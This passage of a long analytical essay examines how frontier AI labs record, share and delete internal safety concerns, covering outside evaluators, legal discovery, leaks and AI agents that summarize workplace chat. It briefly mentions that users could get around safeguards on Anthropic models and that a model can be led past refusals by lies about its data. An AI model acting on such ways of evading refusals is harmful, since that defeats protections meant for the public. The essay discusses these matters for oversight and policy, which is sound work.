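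The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also asked it to share their letter with staff. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls the clarity of the resulting rules a key early test of whether OpenAI means it.

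If any of the three sued under SB 53, their warnings to managers might count as protected reports, but their messages to Greenblatt probably would not. They would need to show that the warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to give a court its detailed reasons and supporting evidence, which it has not made public.

### What the next author has to guess

If the evaluator worked at Anthropic and wanted to ask METR whether length limits have spoiled tests at other labs, she would have a written rule to follow. In October the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems, and told staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, customer data and legally privileged documents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, according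 to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A fault in the grading software is in none of the excluded categories, so she can tell METR about it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and its rules are tighter. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that the industry has no standards for this work yet.

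Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Under these terms, the evaluator would know what to expect, but she might still be discouraged from talking because her employer would hear about the conversation before it properly began.

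One of the four agreements offers an indirect route to the board. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions in the public report, but the complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce found the cut-off answers, the directors on that committee would read about them even if they were redacted from the public report.

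Labs have a reason to be strict about disclosure. NDTV reports that the facts an evaluator needs to judge a risk are sometimes ones the company regards as crucial trade secrets. Someone who describes a new model design to a friend at a nonprofit may give a competitor a year's head start, whatever their motive.

Vague rules protect secrets poorly. Suppose twenty evaluators each want to ask an outsider something, and eighteen of the questions are harmless. A clear rule would stop the other two. After three unexplained dismissals, perhaps fifteen of the twenty decide not to ask, but the two with dangerous questions may still go ahead, since reckless people worry less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right, because employees can't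 learn what is allowed from either side's account.

Some employees will keep asking, but by phone or over coffee so that they leave no written record. This protects them from a search of their messages, but it also deprives them of their best defence, which is a record showing that they left confidential details out. Sutskever made the same tradeoff in 2023 when he used a disappearing email.

Vague rules hurt the company as well. If half the staff use an unapproved app to chat with outside researchers, managers can choose whom to discipline for it. Even a well-deserved dismissal then looks like punishment for something else, and the company can defend itself only by revealing the details it wanted to protect.

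A lab could fit most of what its staff need to know into one paragraph:

> You may tell METR's staff what is wrong with a test, and who is deciding what to do about it, without asking anyone first. Ask the security team before you share test questions, model answers or grading code, and it will reply within one working day. Never share model designs or customer data. Write in the channel we share with METR, which keeps every message. If you share something by mistake, tell us within a day and we won't punish you for it.

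Managers could read that channel, so it wouldn't help someone whose concern is about her manager. METR has proposed that labs also allow private interviews with staff. A lab could apply the same limits to what staff say in them without listening in.

### A letter written for a thousand signatures

In late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published a letter of about 160 words. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" that progress.

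The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, when Mowshowitz analysed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Wang later counted 1,386. According to an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text.

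It drew so many signatures partly because of what it left out. The signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and used "pace", a word Wang had coined for this purpose, instead of "pause". They didn't say how likely a catastrophe was or what it would look like, so someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%.

Sutskever's memo went to three people, who could act on its dozens of specific claims at once but couldn't repeat them. The letter, by contrast, contained no secrets and accused nobody, so the signers could show it to anyone and no company had to investigate a leak. But it gave the government no new facts about any model, and nobody could have used it to stop a particular launch.

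Signing was fairly safe because the signers' bosses had signed too. Wang lost her job about two months later, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed by then, so her signature alone does little to explain why. A letter is also a weaker measure of dissent when the chief executive has signed it. Some employees may have signed because they were frightened, and others because their company had said it agreed.

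The evaluator could use the same method. She can't publish the 90 answers or the score, but testers from several labs could jointly ask every developer to state whether its test software limits the length of answers and what happens to answers that are cut off. The request would reveal nothing about any particular model, and it would give a lab that had never checked a reason to do so.

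## Keeping, deleting and leaking the record

If people die because somebody used the weapons instructions that the stranger posted, and their families sue the lab, the families' lawyers will read the executives' signed note aloud in court. The note protected the executives from looking careless, but it also shows that they knew the bioweapons test was faulty and launched anyway.

American juries can award punitive damages when a company knowingly disregarded a danger. Lawyers usually use the company's internal documents to prove what it knew. In 1978 a California jury saw Ford's crash-test results for the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

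People also misread such documents. The famous "Pinto memo" valued a human life at about $200,000 and weighed that against the cost of a safer design. But the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in 1991 that Ford wrote the memo for a federal regulator, took the $200,000 figure from that regulator, and was analyzing rollover fires in all American cars. An executive who knows this story may not want to sign a sentence about accepting a risk.

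### What the families' lawyers can get

*Legal discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. In US federal courts, a party can ask for anything that bears on a claim or defense, including chat messages as well as signed memos, provided that the request is proportionate and no legal privilege applies.

| What the evaluator and her colleagues produced | What discovery can reach |
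|---|---|
| Her direct message to a colleague | The text, if the lab still has it |
| The arithmetic in her notebook channel | The text and everyone's replies |
| The shared draft of her memo | Surviving versions, including comments in the margins |
| Texts about the launch on her own phone | Often these too, if she used the phone for work |
| The head of testing's call with her | No document, but lawyers can question both of them under oath |
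| The executives' signed note | All of it, unless they wrote it to get legal advice |

Unless a law says otherwise, a company may delete what it likes until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, it must stop routinely deleting anything relevant, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. If it loses messages it should have kept, the judge can order steps to repair the damage to the other side's case. If it destroyed them on purpose to keep them out of the case, the judge can tell jurors to assume the messages would have hurt the company's case, or rule against the company outright.

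A *retention rule* sets how long a company keeps messages and documents before deleting them. If the lab deletes chats after 30 days, the evaluator's post from 3 March disappears on 2 April. Nobody expects a lawsuit yet, so the deletion is probably legal. When the families sue a year later, only the decision file can show that she objected.

### How companies prepare

Short retention rules have legitimate purposes, such as protecting employees' privacy and leaving less for a hacker to steal. They also leave less for opposing lawyers to obtain. The Supreme Court accepted this purpose as normal in 2005, when it overturned the conviction of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for destroying documents.

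Companies also have staff copy in a lawyer, because attorney-client privilege protects messages that people send to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the lab would still have to admit that its software cut off 90 answers. It also may not protect a message that a lawyer received but wasn't asked to advise on. Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two collections of pirated books. Staff had discussed the deletion in Slack channels such as "excise-libgen". In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over many of the messages, because they contained no request for legal advice. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling.

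Other companies train staff to avoid incriminating words or to discuss sensitive subjects by phone. Individuals also limit the record on their own initiative, as Sutskever did when he sent OpenAI's directors a disappearing email.

All of this makes the evaluator's work harder. If she addresses her memo to a lawyer, the lab may restrict who can read it, and the engineer who knows about typing "continue" may never see it. If she has learned to avoid the word "dangerous", she may report "some grading variance" instead, and executives are unlikely to delay a launch to investigate that.

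### Google's chats and "Communicate with Care"

In September 2008, when regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google told employees in a memo to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects. It also made its internal chat "off the record" by default. David Streitfeld described the memo in The New York Times in 2024.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of Android apps. Google's chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless somebody turned history on. Nearly 400 employees were under a litigation hold, but Google left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and save those by hand. In some surviving chats, employees asked one another to turn history off before discussing something sensitive.

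In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had fallen "strikingly short" of its duty to preserve evidence. The company could have turned on chat history for everyone under the litigation hold, but did so only that February, two and a half years into the case. At the trial that autumn, Epic's lawyers showed a 2021 chat in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked to turn the history off and then apparently tried to delete the request. Donato also heard testimony about "fake privilege", employees' habit of marking messages as legal communications when they didn't need legal advice.

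He called Google's conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice" and said it was the most disturbing evidence of its kind he had seen in a decade as a judge. He told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. In December 2023 they found for Epic on every claim. Nobody can say how much the missing chats affected the verdict, since Epic had plenty of other evidence.

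The US government's case over Google's search engine dealt at more length with Google's "Communicate with Care" training, which told staff to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and mark them as privileged. A 2011 presentation for the search team advised employees to avoid the terms "market share" and "dominance", as well as metaphors about war, sports, winning or losing.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, and that it had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. He did not penalize Google for deleting chats, because he had already found against it on the main claims and a penalty would not have changed the ruling. He warned that Google might not escape a penalty in the next case.

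In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google in an advertising technology case, wrote that the company's handling of evidence and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", but she didn't need to decide whether they were.

Three judges criticized Google severely, but only Donato told a jury to consider holding the missing chats against it. The deleted messages might have been worse for Google than the criticism was. A cynical lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that a 24-hour rule is worth the risk, as long as the company turns it off promptly when it is sued.

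### When that company also owns an AI lab

Google DeepMind's parent company developed these habits in disputes over advertising, search and apps. None of the three judges examined whether DeepMind had lost any messages about AI safety, and nothing public shows that it did. But if a tester there had messaged a colleague in 2022 to say that a length limit was spoiling a test, the default setting would have deleted the message the next day.

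The training could also do damage, because someone who has learned not to write "dominance" may hesitate to write "catastrophe" too. DeepMind's safety staff need to use alarming words when they are accurate, and a general warning about careless language doesn't help them tell a precise alarm from a careless one.

A lawsuit about another part of Google can also expose the lab's documents, and DeepMind researchers may have to hand over chats even if they don't work on app stores or advertising. In 2025, at hearings on what to do about Google's search monopoly, government lawyers questioned Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, about the data Google used to train its AI. One internal document showed that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, or fragments of text, after excluding publishers who had opted out.

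Google could separate the two subjects by always keeping history on in chats about model tests or releases, even when there is no lawsuit. Its lawyers would dislike this, but employees would know that any warnings they typed would be saved.

### Greg Brockman's private notes

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its purpose as a charity. The lawsuit made public years of emails, texts and testimony about who should control the company.

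An email Sutskever sent in September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, is a good example of a written safety concern. Writing for himself and Brockman, he told Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence. In the same email, he told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgment during the negotiations. Musk replied the same day, saying he had had enough. The public could not read the email until seven years later.

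Brockman also kept private notes in which he considered his motives. In November 2017 he wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". Elsewhere he wrote that if they committed to remaining a nonprofit and changed course three months later, "it was a lie". He also asked himself what would take his wealth to $1 billion.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026 when she ruled that the case should go to trial. OpenAI published longer passages and accused Musk's side of removing the context, which does matter. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that in early 2018 Musk himself proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Brockman was evidently arguing with himself during a struggle for control, and people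 write things in such notes that they would soon reject.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury unanimously found, after a three-week trial, that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the claim about the charity and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the whole case. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has filed an appeal there in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.

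The jury decided only when Musk should have known of the change, so no court ruled on whether Brockman had been dishonest, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Brockman's notes are public anyway. Even a lawsuit that fails completely can make a company's internal files public, so a lab that expects to win can't assume its documents will stay private.

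### Anthropic's leaks

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) gives its date. Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the message he conceded that the deals would enrich "dictators". But he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it would be much harder to keep up with other frontier labs without it.

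He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* shows how this looked from outside. For staff, the message was a fairly good account of a hard decision. It stated the benefit, the downside and the conflict with his earlier position, when he could have announced the investment without mentioning dictators.

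The next leak did more harm. On Friday 27 February 2026, the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Amodei wrote his post to staff within hours, and The Information published it the following Wednesday.

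In the leaked memo, Anthropic's CEO called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", its employees "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons". He also said that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company hadn't given "dictator-style praise to Trump". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that the remarks upset people who had sided with Anthropic, who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position.

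Amodei also raised a specific safety concern in the post, arguing that a model can't tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans. A user can therefore get past its refusals by lying about the data, as The Decoder reports. That argument would have embarrassed nobody if he had posted it separately. A writer who expects leaks can still be frank, but should keep technical objections apart from insults.

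Amodei apologized for the post's tone that Thursday, called the post out of date and said Anthropic hadn't leaked it or asked anyone else to, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump*. The Pentagon formally confirmed the designation that week.

It is hard to tell how much the leak changed. The Pentagon had announced its plan before anyone outside Anthropic could read the post, so the post didn't start the dispute. Albergotti reports that the White House had been looking for a way to de-escalate, and that fury over the post pushed officials to carry out the threat. A story on The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* page says that the memo derailed the talks. In *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling*, Newcomer, Weber and colleagues (2026) thought that what Amodei had written was obviously true but terribly timed.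 Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic anyway would have found the leak a convenient excuse.

In June 2026, during another crisis at Anthropic, The New York Times quoted chats among the company's staff. Amazon's chief executive had warned the Treasury secretary that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. By then reporters were reading employees' conversations as well as Amodei's posts, so he could no longer prevent the next leak by writing more carefully himself.

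That dispute also shows why outsiders want these documents. An administration official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known its safeguards could fail and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Both statements could be true. To learn what the company knew, outsiders would need the testers' messages and the decision file from before the release.

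### New limits on selling shares

Little suggests that Amodei became guarded after his apology. In late July 2026, The Information still described him as unusually open with employees. He still sometimes spoke bluntly on Slack, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of its report. This may partly reflect his reputation, since the account quotes no recent post.

It is harder to judge whether the leaks led Anthropic to tighten access, because it hasn't publicly tied any new restriction to them. It gave other reasons when it restricted the full text of its Risk Reports that July. Amodei had described a similar approach on a podcast in 2023, saying he wanted to limit access to the few secrets that really needed protection and be as open as possible about everything else.

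Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 brought new limits on trading shares, but not on reading internal documents. Most employees will have to use a 10b5-1 plan to sell their shares. This is a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Other large companies usually reserve such plans for senior people. One purpose of Anthropic's requirement is to let executives keep discussing sensitive information with staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

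US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. In the invented example, a colleague who read the evaluator's post on 3 March and scheduled a sale that day couldn't sell before 2 May with the 60-day wait. By then everyone would know whether the model had launched on 24 March, so the lab could leave the evaluator's post in an open channel with much less fear of insider trading.

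The trading plans leave gaps. Before they become compulsory, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. If an evaluator found a serious fault that week, the lawyers would have good reason to keep it quiet. The plans also can't stop someone from tipping off a friend.

Anthropic was stricter with the bankers who handled the listing. It shared most documents through a service that recorded who had opened which page, printed each banker's name across the text and blocked saving, according to Khaleej Times. Leaks continued anyway. Similar software on a lab's safety documents might catch a careless leaker, but employees would know that a manager could find out whenever they opened a colleague's worrying test result.

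A stock market listing also exposes a company to lawsuits from public shareholders, who may claim when the share price falls that the company hid a risk from them. In most such cases, discovery can't begin until a judge decides that the complaint is strong enough to proceed. The shareholders' lawyers therefore start with former employees and leaked documents, which makes leaks more valuable to them.

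### Do exposures punish honest writing?

One view is that leaks and lawsuits unfairly hurt people who write down their misgivings, since someone who made the same decisions without any would have left nothing to quote. Amodei's message about the Gulf embarrassed him because he had admitted the downside. Brockman's notes hurt him because he had written down a moral objection to something he was considering.

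Uncertain concerns are the most likely to be left out of the record. The evaluator's estimate of a 5% chance that the true score was above the danger line was honest and useful. But a jury would hear that three executives took a one-in-twenty chance of arming a murderer to save two days. A lawyer who has seen this happen will tell the next evaluator to leave out the number, and the next executives will have to decide without it.

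The opposing view is that outsiders would otherwise learn only what companies choose to tell them. Google had no plans to publish its advice about metaphors, and OpenAI hadn't made Brockman's thoughts about money public. Companies do sometimes reveal their own failures, as Anthropic did with its switched-off bioweapons filters. But a company that does this chooses the wording and the date, and it rarely includes what its leaders privately thought.

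The second view is stronger for lawsuits than for leaks, because in court each side can add missing context and a judge decides what is relevant. But lawsuits can be slow. Brockman's notes took more than eight years to become public, and a delay that long is no use to anyone deciding whether a model should launch this month. A leak can arrive within days, but the leaker chooses the passage, and far more reporters will be interested in a quarrel between chief executives than in 90 cut-off answers.

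Having no record also gives a company only limited protection. If the lab has no record of the evaluator's objection, the families' lawyers can still question her under oath, and a jury may wonder why nobody wrote anything down. The signed note records the executives' reasons, so it would hurt them more than having no record only if those reasons were bad or the jury disregarded them because of the 5%.

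A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem for American hospitals. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organization, and patients who sue generally can't obtain that analysis. They can still get the medical records, which show what happened. Congress could give AI labs similar protection for an evaluator's estimates and her colleagues' arguments, but not for the test results, the dates or the decision. Labs would be tempted to label everything as analysis. Hospitals have been too, and courts have had to decide which of their documents qualify.

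### What the law makes developers keep

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have protected the evaluator's evidence. It would have made large developers keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Nobody could repeat the bioweapons test without knowing about the length limit, so the lab would have had to keep the grading settings.

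Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language close to that of California's SB 53. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed (never in force) | The full safety protocol and repeatable test records | While the model is in use, plus five years |
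| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | Anything the developer blacks out of the safety documents it has to publish | Five years |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice, after a serious incident | Records of the incident and the response | At least five years |

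The two American laws therefore preserve much less than they seem to. If the lab published its 26% score without blacking anything out, this rule wouldn't require it to keep the 90 answers, the grading code or the evaluator's post. The European code requires more, because signatories must keep their evaluation results and track the key decisions in their risk assessments. But a company could keep a complete account of its decision to launch and still let her objection be deleted automatically with the rest of the month's chat.

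Stockbrokers face a much broader duty under American rules, which require them to keep their business communications, including routine messages, for at least three years. Many of their employees switched to WhatsApp and personal phones. JPMorgan paid $200 million in fines over this in December 2021, and regulators have since fined dozens of other firms. A law that made AI labs save every message would probably push some safety concerns onto Signal, where neither colleagues nor investigators could find them.

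A lab could adopt a narrower rule, keeping its decision files, test records and launch channels until five years after a model goes out of use and deleting ordinary chat after a month. It should display the retention period at the top of each channel. An evaluator could then check her arithmetic with a friend in ordinary chat before posting her objection in a channel the lab keeps.

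## When AI models write and read the documents

Anthropic's model, Claude, reads many of the channels where the company's staff discuss their work. Employees ask it to draft documents and summarize long threads. It also posts a daily briefing in #anthropic-times on conversations in dozens of other channels, according to Slack. An executive who never opens the testing team's channel might learn from such a briefing that the software cut off 90 answers, or might see nothing alarming in it and still feel well informed.

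Since June 2026 other companies have had access to a similar service, Claude Tag. Anyone in a Slack channel can assign it a task by typing @Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* describes an ambient mode in which Claude joins conversations unprompted to pass on information from elsewhere in the company or follow up on forgotten threads. If nobody has answered the evaluator's memo after two days, an automatic reminder would save her from nagging.

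### From hundreds of messages to forty lines

Slack doesn't explain how Claude chooses what goes into #anthropic-times. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag is more detailed. The in-house briefing may work differently, but the steps below show where a concern could be left out.

1. Somebody writes the instructions and sets a schedule. Claude runs the task with whatever access an administrator has given to that channel.
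2. Claude gathers messages. It can read a channel's full history only if someone has added it there, as Anthropic explains. It can search other public channels by keyword, but it can't see direct messages between colleagues. A search for "safety concern" would miss a post that talks only about truncated answers.
3. Some messages don't reach it. If someone brings Claude into a thread midway, it gets a window of the messages, not all of them. It also stops following a channel's new top-level posts after about 100, unless it has posted there or somebody mentions it.
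4. Claude picks what seems to matter. If the instructions ask for decisions, launches and incidents, the evaluator's doubt is none of these yet.
5. It shortens each item to a line or two.

*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a case in which Claude was misled by a partial Slack thread. Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing at Anthropic, had it turn the discussion into a document for customers. She noticed that the framing was off because Claude had worked from a truncated thread, and she pasted in the rest. She could spot the problem because she knew the discussion, but people who read a digest because they haven't read the channels would have no way to notice a similar error.

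Another employee, Steph Soderborg, asked Claude to read every channel on incidents, escalations, support and product feedback, and to list the problems that large customers had reported that week. In about 50 minutes it condensed some 120 findings into 37 issues. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more, so its first list had missed at least 15 of 52 issues, or 29%. This was a single job, described in an article that promotes the product. Soderborg might have missed more issues if she had done the job by hand, which she thinks would have taken her a week.

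A digest also makes its readers miss the same things. Suppose twenty people could get the rerun ordered, and each has a one-in-seven chance of coming across the evaluator's post unaided. If they read independently, about three see it on average, and the chance that nobody does is under 5%. If all twenty instead rely on a digest that includes her post 60% of the time, twelve see it on average, but the chance that nobody does is 40%. A lab with a good digest still needs a few people who read the channels themselves.

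If her post does get in, much depends on the wording. Her 200-word memo might become this:

> Testing: team discussing length limits in grading software; possible rerun under consideration.

Or it might become this:

> An evaluator says the bioweapons score of 26% in the launch memo is too low and asks for two days to rerun 90 answers before Friday's approval. No executive has replied.

Nobody would postpone a launch after reading the first line. The second gives the claim, the request and the deadline, but omits her view that the true score is probably still below the danger threshold. Forty items would take five minutes to read at the second line's length and two minutes at the first's, so whoever runs the digest will be tempted to shorten them.

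Models have often dropped such qualifications. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize too broadly, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Those models are now obsolete, and the study didn't test summaries of chat threads, so a lab would have to repeat the test on its own digest.

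### A new argument for open channels

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) argues that AI agents give companies a new reason to keep internal communication open. Agents learn about a company from text they can search, such as chat, code, documents and meeting notes, so they can't take into account something two people settled in a corridor. Anthropic's teams therefore make new channels public by default and set access for whole workspaces rather than for each document. As a result, agents stop proposing projects that a meeting has already dropped, and they find relevant work in other teams that people would have missed.

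Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells these agents, but it fits the evaluator's case well. Suppose the head of the launch asks Claude to draft the launch memo. A thorough draft could include the evaluator's objection beside the 26% if she raised it in an open channel. But if she raised it only in a direct message to the head of testing, the draft will give the score without it, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

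Searchable text also goes out of date. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, writes in *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable by AI machines?* (2026) that Anthropic's agents kept asking one employee for T-shirts and mugs because a months-old document about Claude merchandise named that person, whose job had since changed.

A stale note about a safety test would matter more. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag saves notes on a channel's decisions and consults them in later work. If it saved the head of testing's first answer, that the length limit is harmless, it might keep repeating that answer after he had conceded that users can type "continue". Anyone in the channel can correct a note if they know it exists. Anthropic suggests having Claude review its notes every week.

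Agents may also decide which messages a person sees. Some people at Anthropic have an agent that only batches messages and passes on the most important. This is useful because other agents need so much human attention. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." In interactive sessions, Claude spends around 80% of the time waiting for a human, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. But an executive with such a filter could miss the evaluator's message without choosing to ignore it.

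Anthropic's lawyers use Claude as a first reader too. It reviews every marketing document before they do, which has cut the wait from a day or more to 30 minutes. After it flagged three points in a newsletter and then cleared one on its own, the lawyer Molly Villagra told it to try to verify such points itself in future. That instruction is sensible for advertising claims but could do harm in a review of a launch memo, because the agent might find the head of testing's assurance, accept it and drop the flag before any person had considered it.

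### River, the agent that refuses direct messages

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has pushed openness further. Its agent, River, works in the company's Slack, where it writes and tests code and looks up data. River declines direct messages from employees and suggests opening a public channel. Shopify's *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026) reproduces an internal post from May in which the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, explains the rule.

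In the previous 30 days, 5,938 employees had worked with River in 4,450 channels. It had written about one in eight of the code changes that Shopify merged in the previous week. Lütke values the rule mainly because people learn by watching. A support engineer sees a colleague get River to find the right log entries, and does the same the next day. More than 100 people take part in Lütke's own channel, and some of them tell him how rusty he is.

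The merge rate, roughly the share of River's changes that Shopify accepted, rose from 36% to 77% in two months, though the company hadn't changed the model. Lütke credits employees who saw where River got stuck and wrote down the information it lacked. He may be right, but staff may instead have learned which tasks to give River, and he had no private version to compare it with. There were about three channels for every four users, so many of these public conversations probably had very few readers.

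If a lab had the same rule, the evaluator's colleagues would see her ask the agent whether the grading code cuts off long answers. One of them might know the answer, but the evaluator might be too embarrassed to ask in front of them. With Claude Tag, she could send a direct message instead.

When people ask a model questions privately, their colleagues may not learn what was asked. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. People now went to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues, and one interviewee said that junior staff came with questions less often. The answers are self-reports, mostly about coding. Still, without River's rule, a junior tester who asks Claude about the length limit and gets a plausible reassurance may leave it there, and no colleague will know that the question came up.

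### Do people still write freely?

O'Connor thinks the biggest drawback of working this way is that many people won't like it. At the Financial Times she can write in the publishing system, where editors see her work in progress, or on her own device. She always chooses her own device because she finds it uncomfortable to have someone, or something, watch her work.

She also cites Ethan Bernstein, an academic who found that too much transparency leads people to hold back and experiment less. In his best-known study, published in 2012, he hung curtains around some production lines at a mobile phone factory in China. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%, because workers had been hiding their better methods from observers.

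Those workers were hiding from managers, and a model that reads a channel makes it much easier for managers to watch what people write. Soderborg once asked Claude to find everyone who had requested a certain feature for a customer. In 26 minutes she had a list of about 24 accounts, with each requester's name, team and original message. The same kind of search could find everyone at a lab who has doubted the bioweapons test. An executive responsible for safety should want that list, but a manager looking for troublemakers might want it too.

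Messages also last longer when an AI model reads them. If someone edits a message in a thread where Claude is working, Claude's transcript keeps both versions. It also keeps messages that are deleted after Claude has read them. If a lab used such a tool and deleted its chats after 30 days, a copy of the evaluator's post might survive by accident, which would please an investigator but not a colleague who had relied on the deletion. The Economist's *You're not sending an e-mail. You're training a model* makes a similar point about AI note-takers, which turn offhand remarks in meetings into permanent records.

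Anthropic's researchers conducted 66 interviews across 58 organizations that use Claude and found fears of workplace surveillance. According to TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, one executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The sample left out organizations that had stopped using Claude, so the findings may understate the problem.

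O'Connor expects private conversations to continue, so the agents' picture of a company will gradually become less accurate. For safety concerns, this would be worse than having no digest. If people discuss their doubts about a launch only by phone, the digest will omit those doubts and executives will still trust it. Slack's Jaime DeLanghe, interviewed by Anthropic, agrees that people retreat into direct messages mainly because they dislike being seen with unfinished work. Her remedy is for colleagues to receive rough drafts in good faith. That may work among colleagues who trust one another, but it won't reassure someone who fears how a stranger will read the post a year later.

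### Memos that nobody struggled to write

Bezos wanted memos because they were hard to write, and a model removes most of the difficulty. Thanki gave Claude a thread of more than 15 messages, with some tension over whether the sales team needed a new document at all. She asked for a one-page explainer without first sorting out what people wanted, and had a two-page draft in about two minutes. She spent most of the next 45 minutes challenging its facts, finding official sources and revising it. She clearly thought hard about accuracy, but a model can produce a smooth draft without settling a disagreement that a person drafting by hand would have had to resolve.

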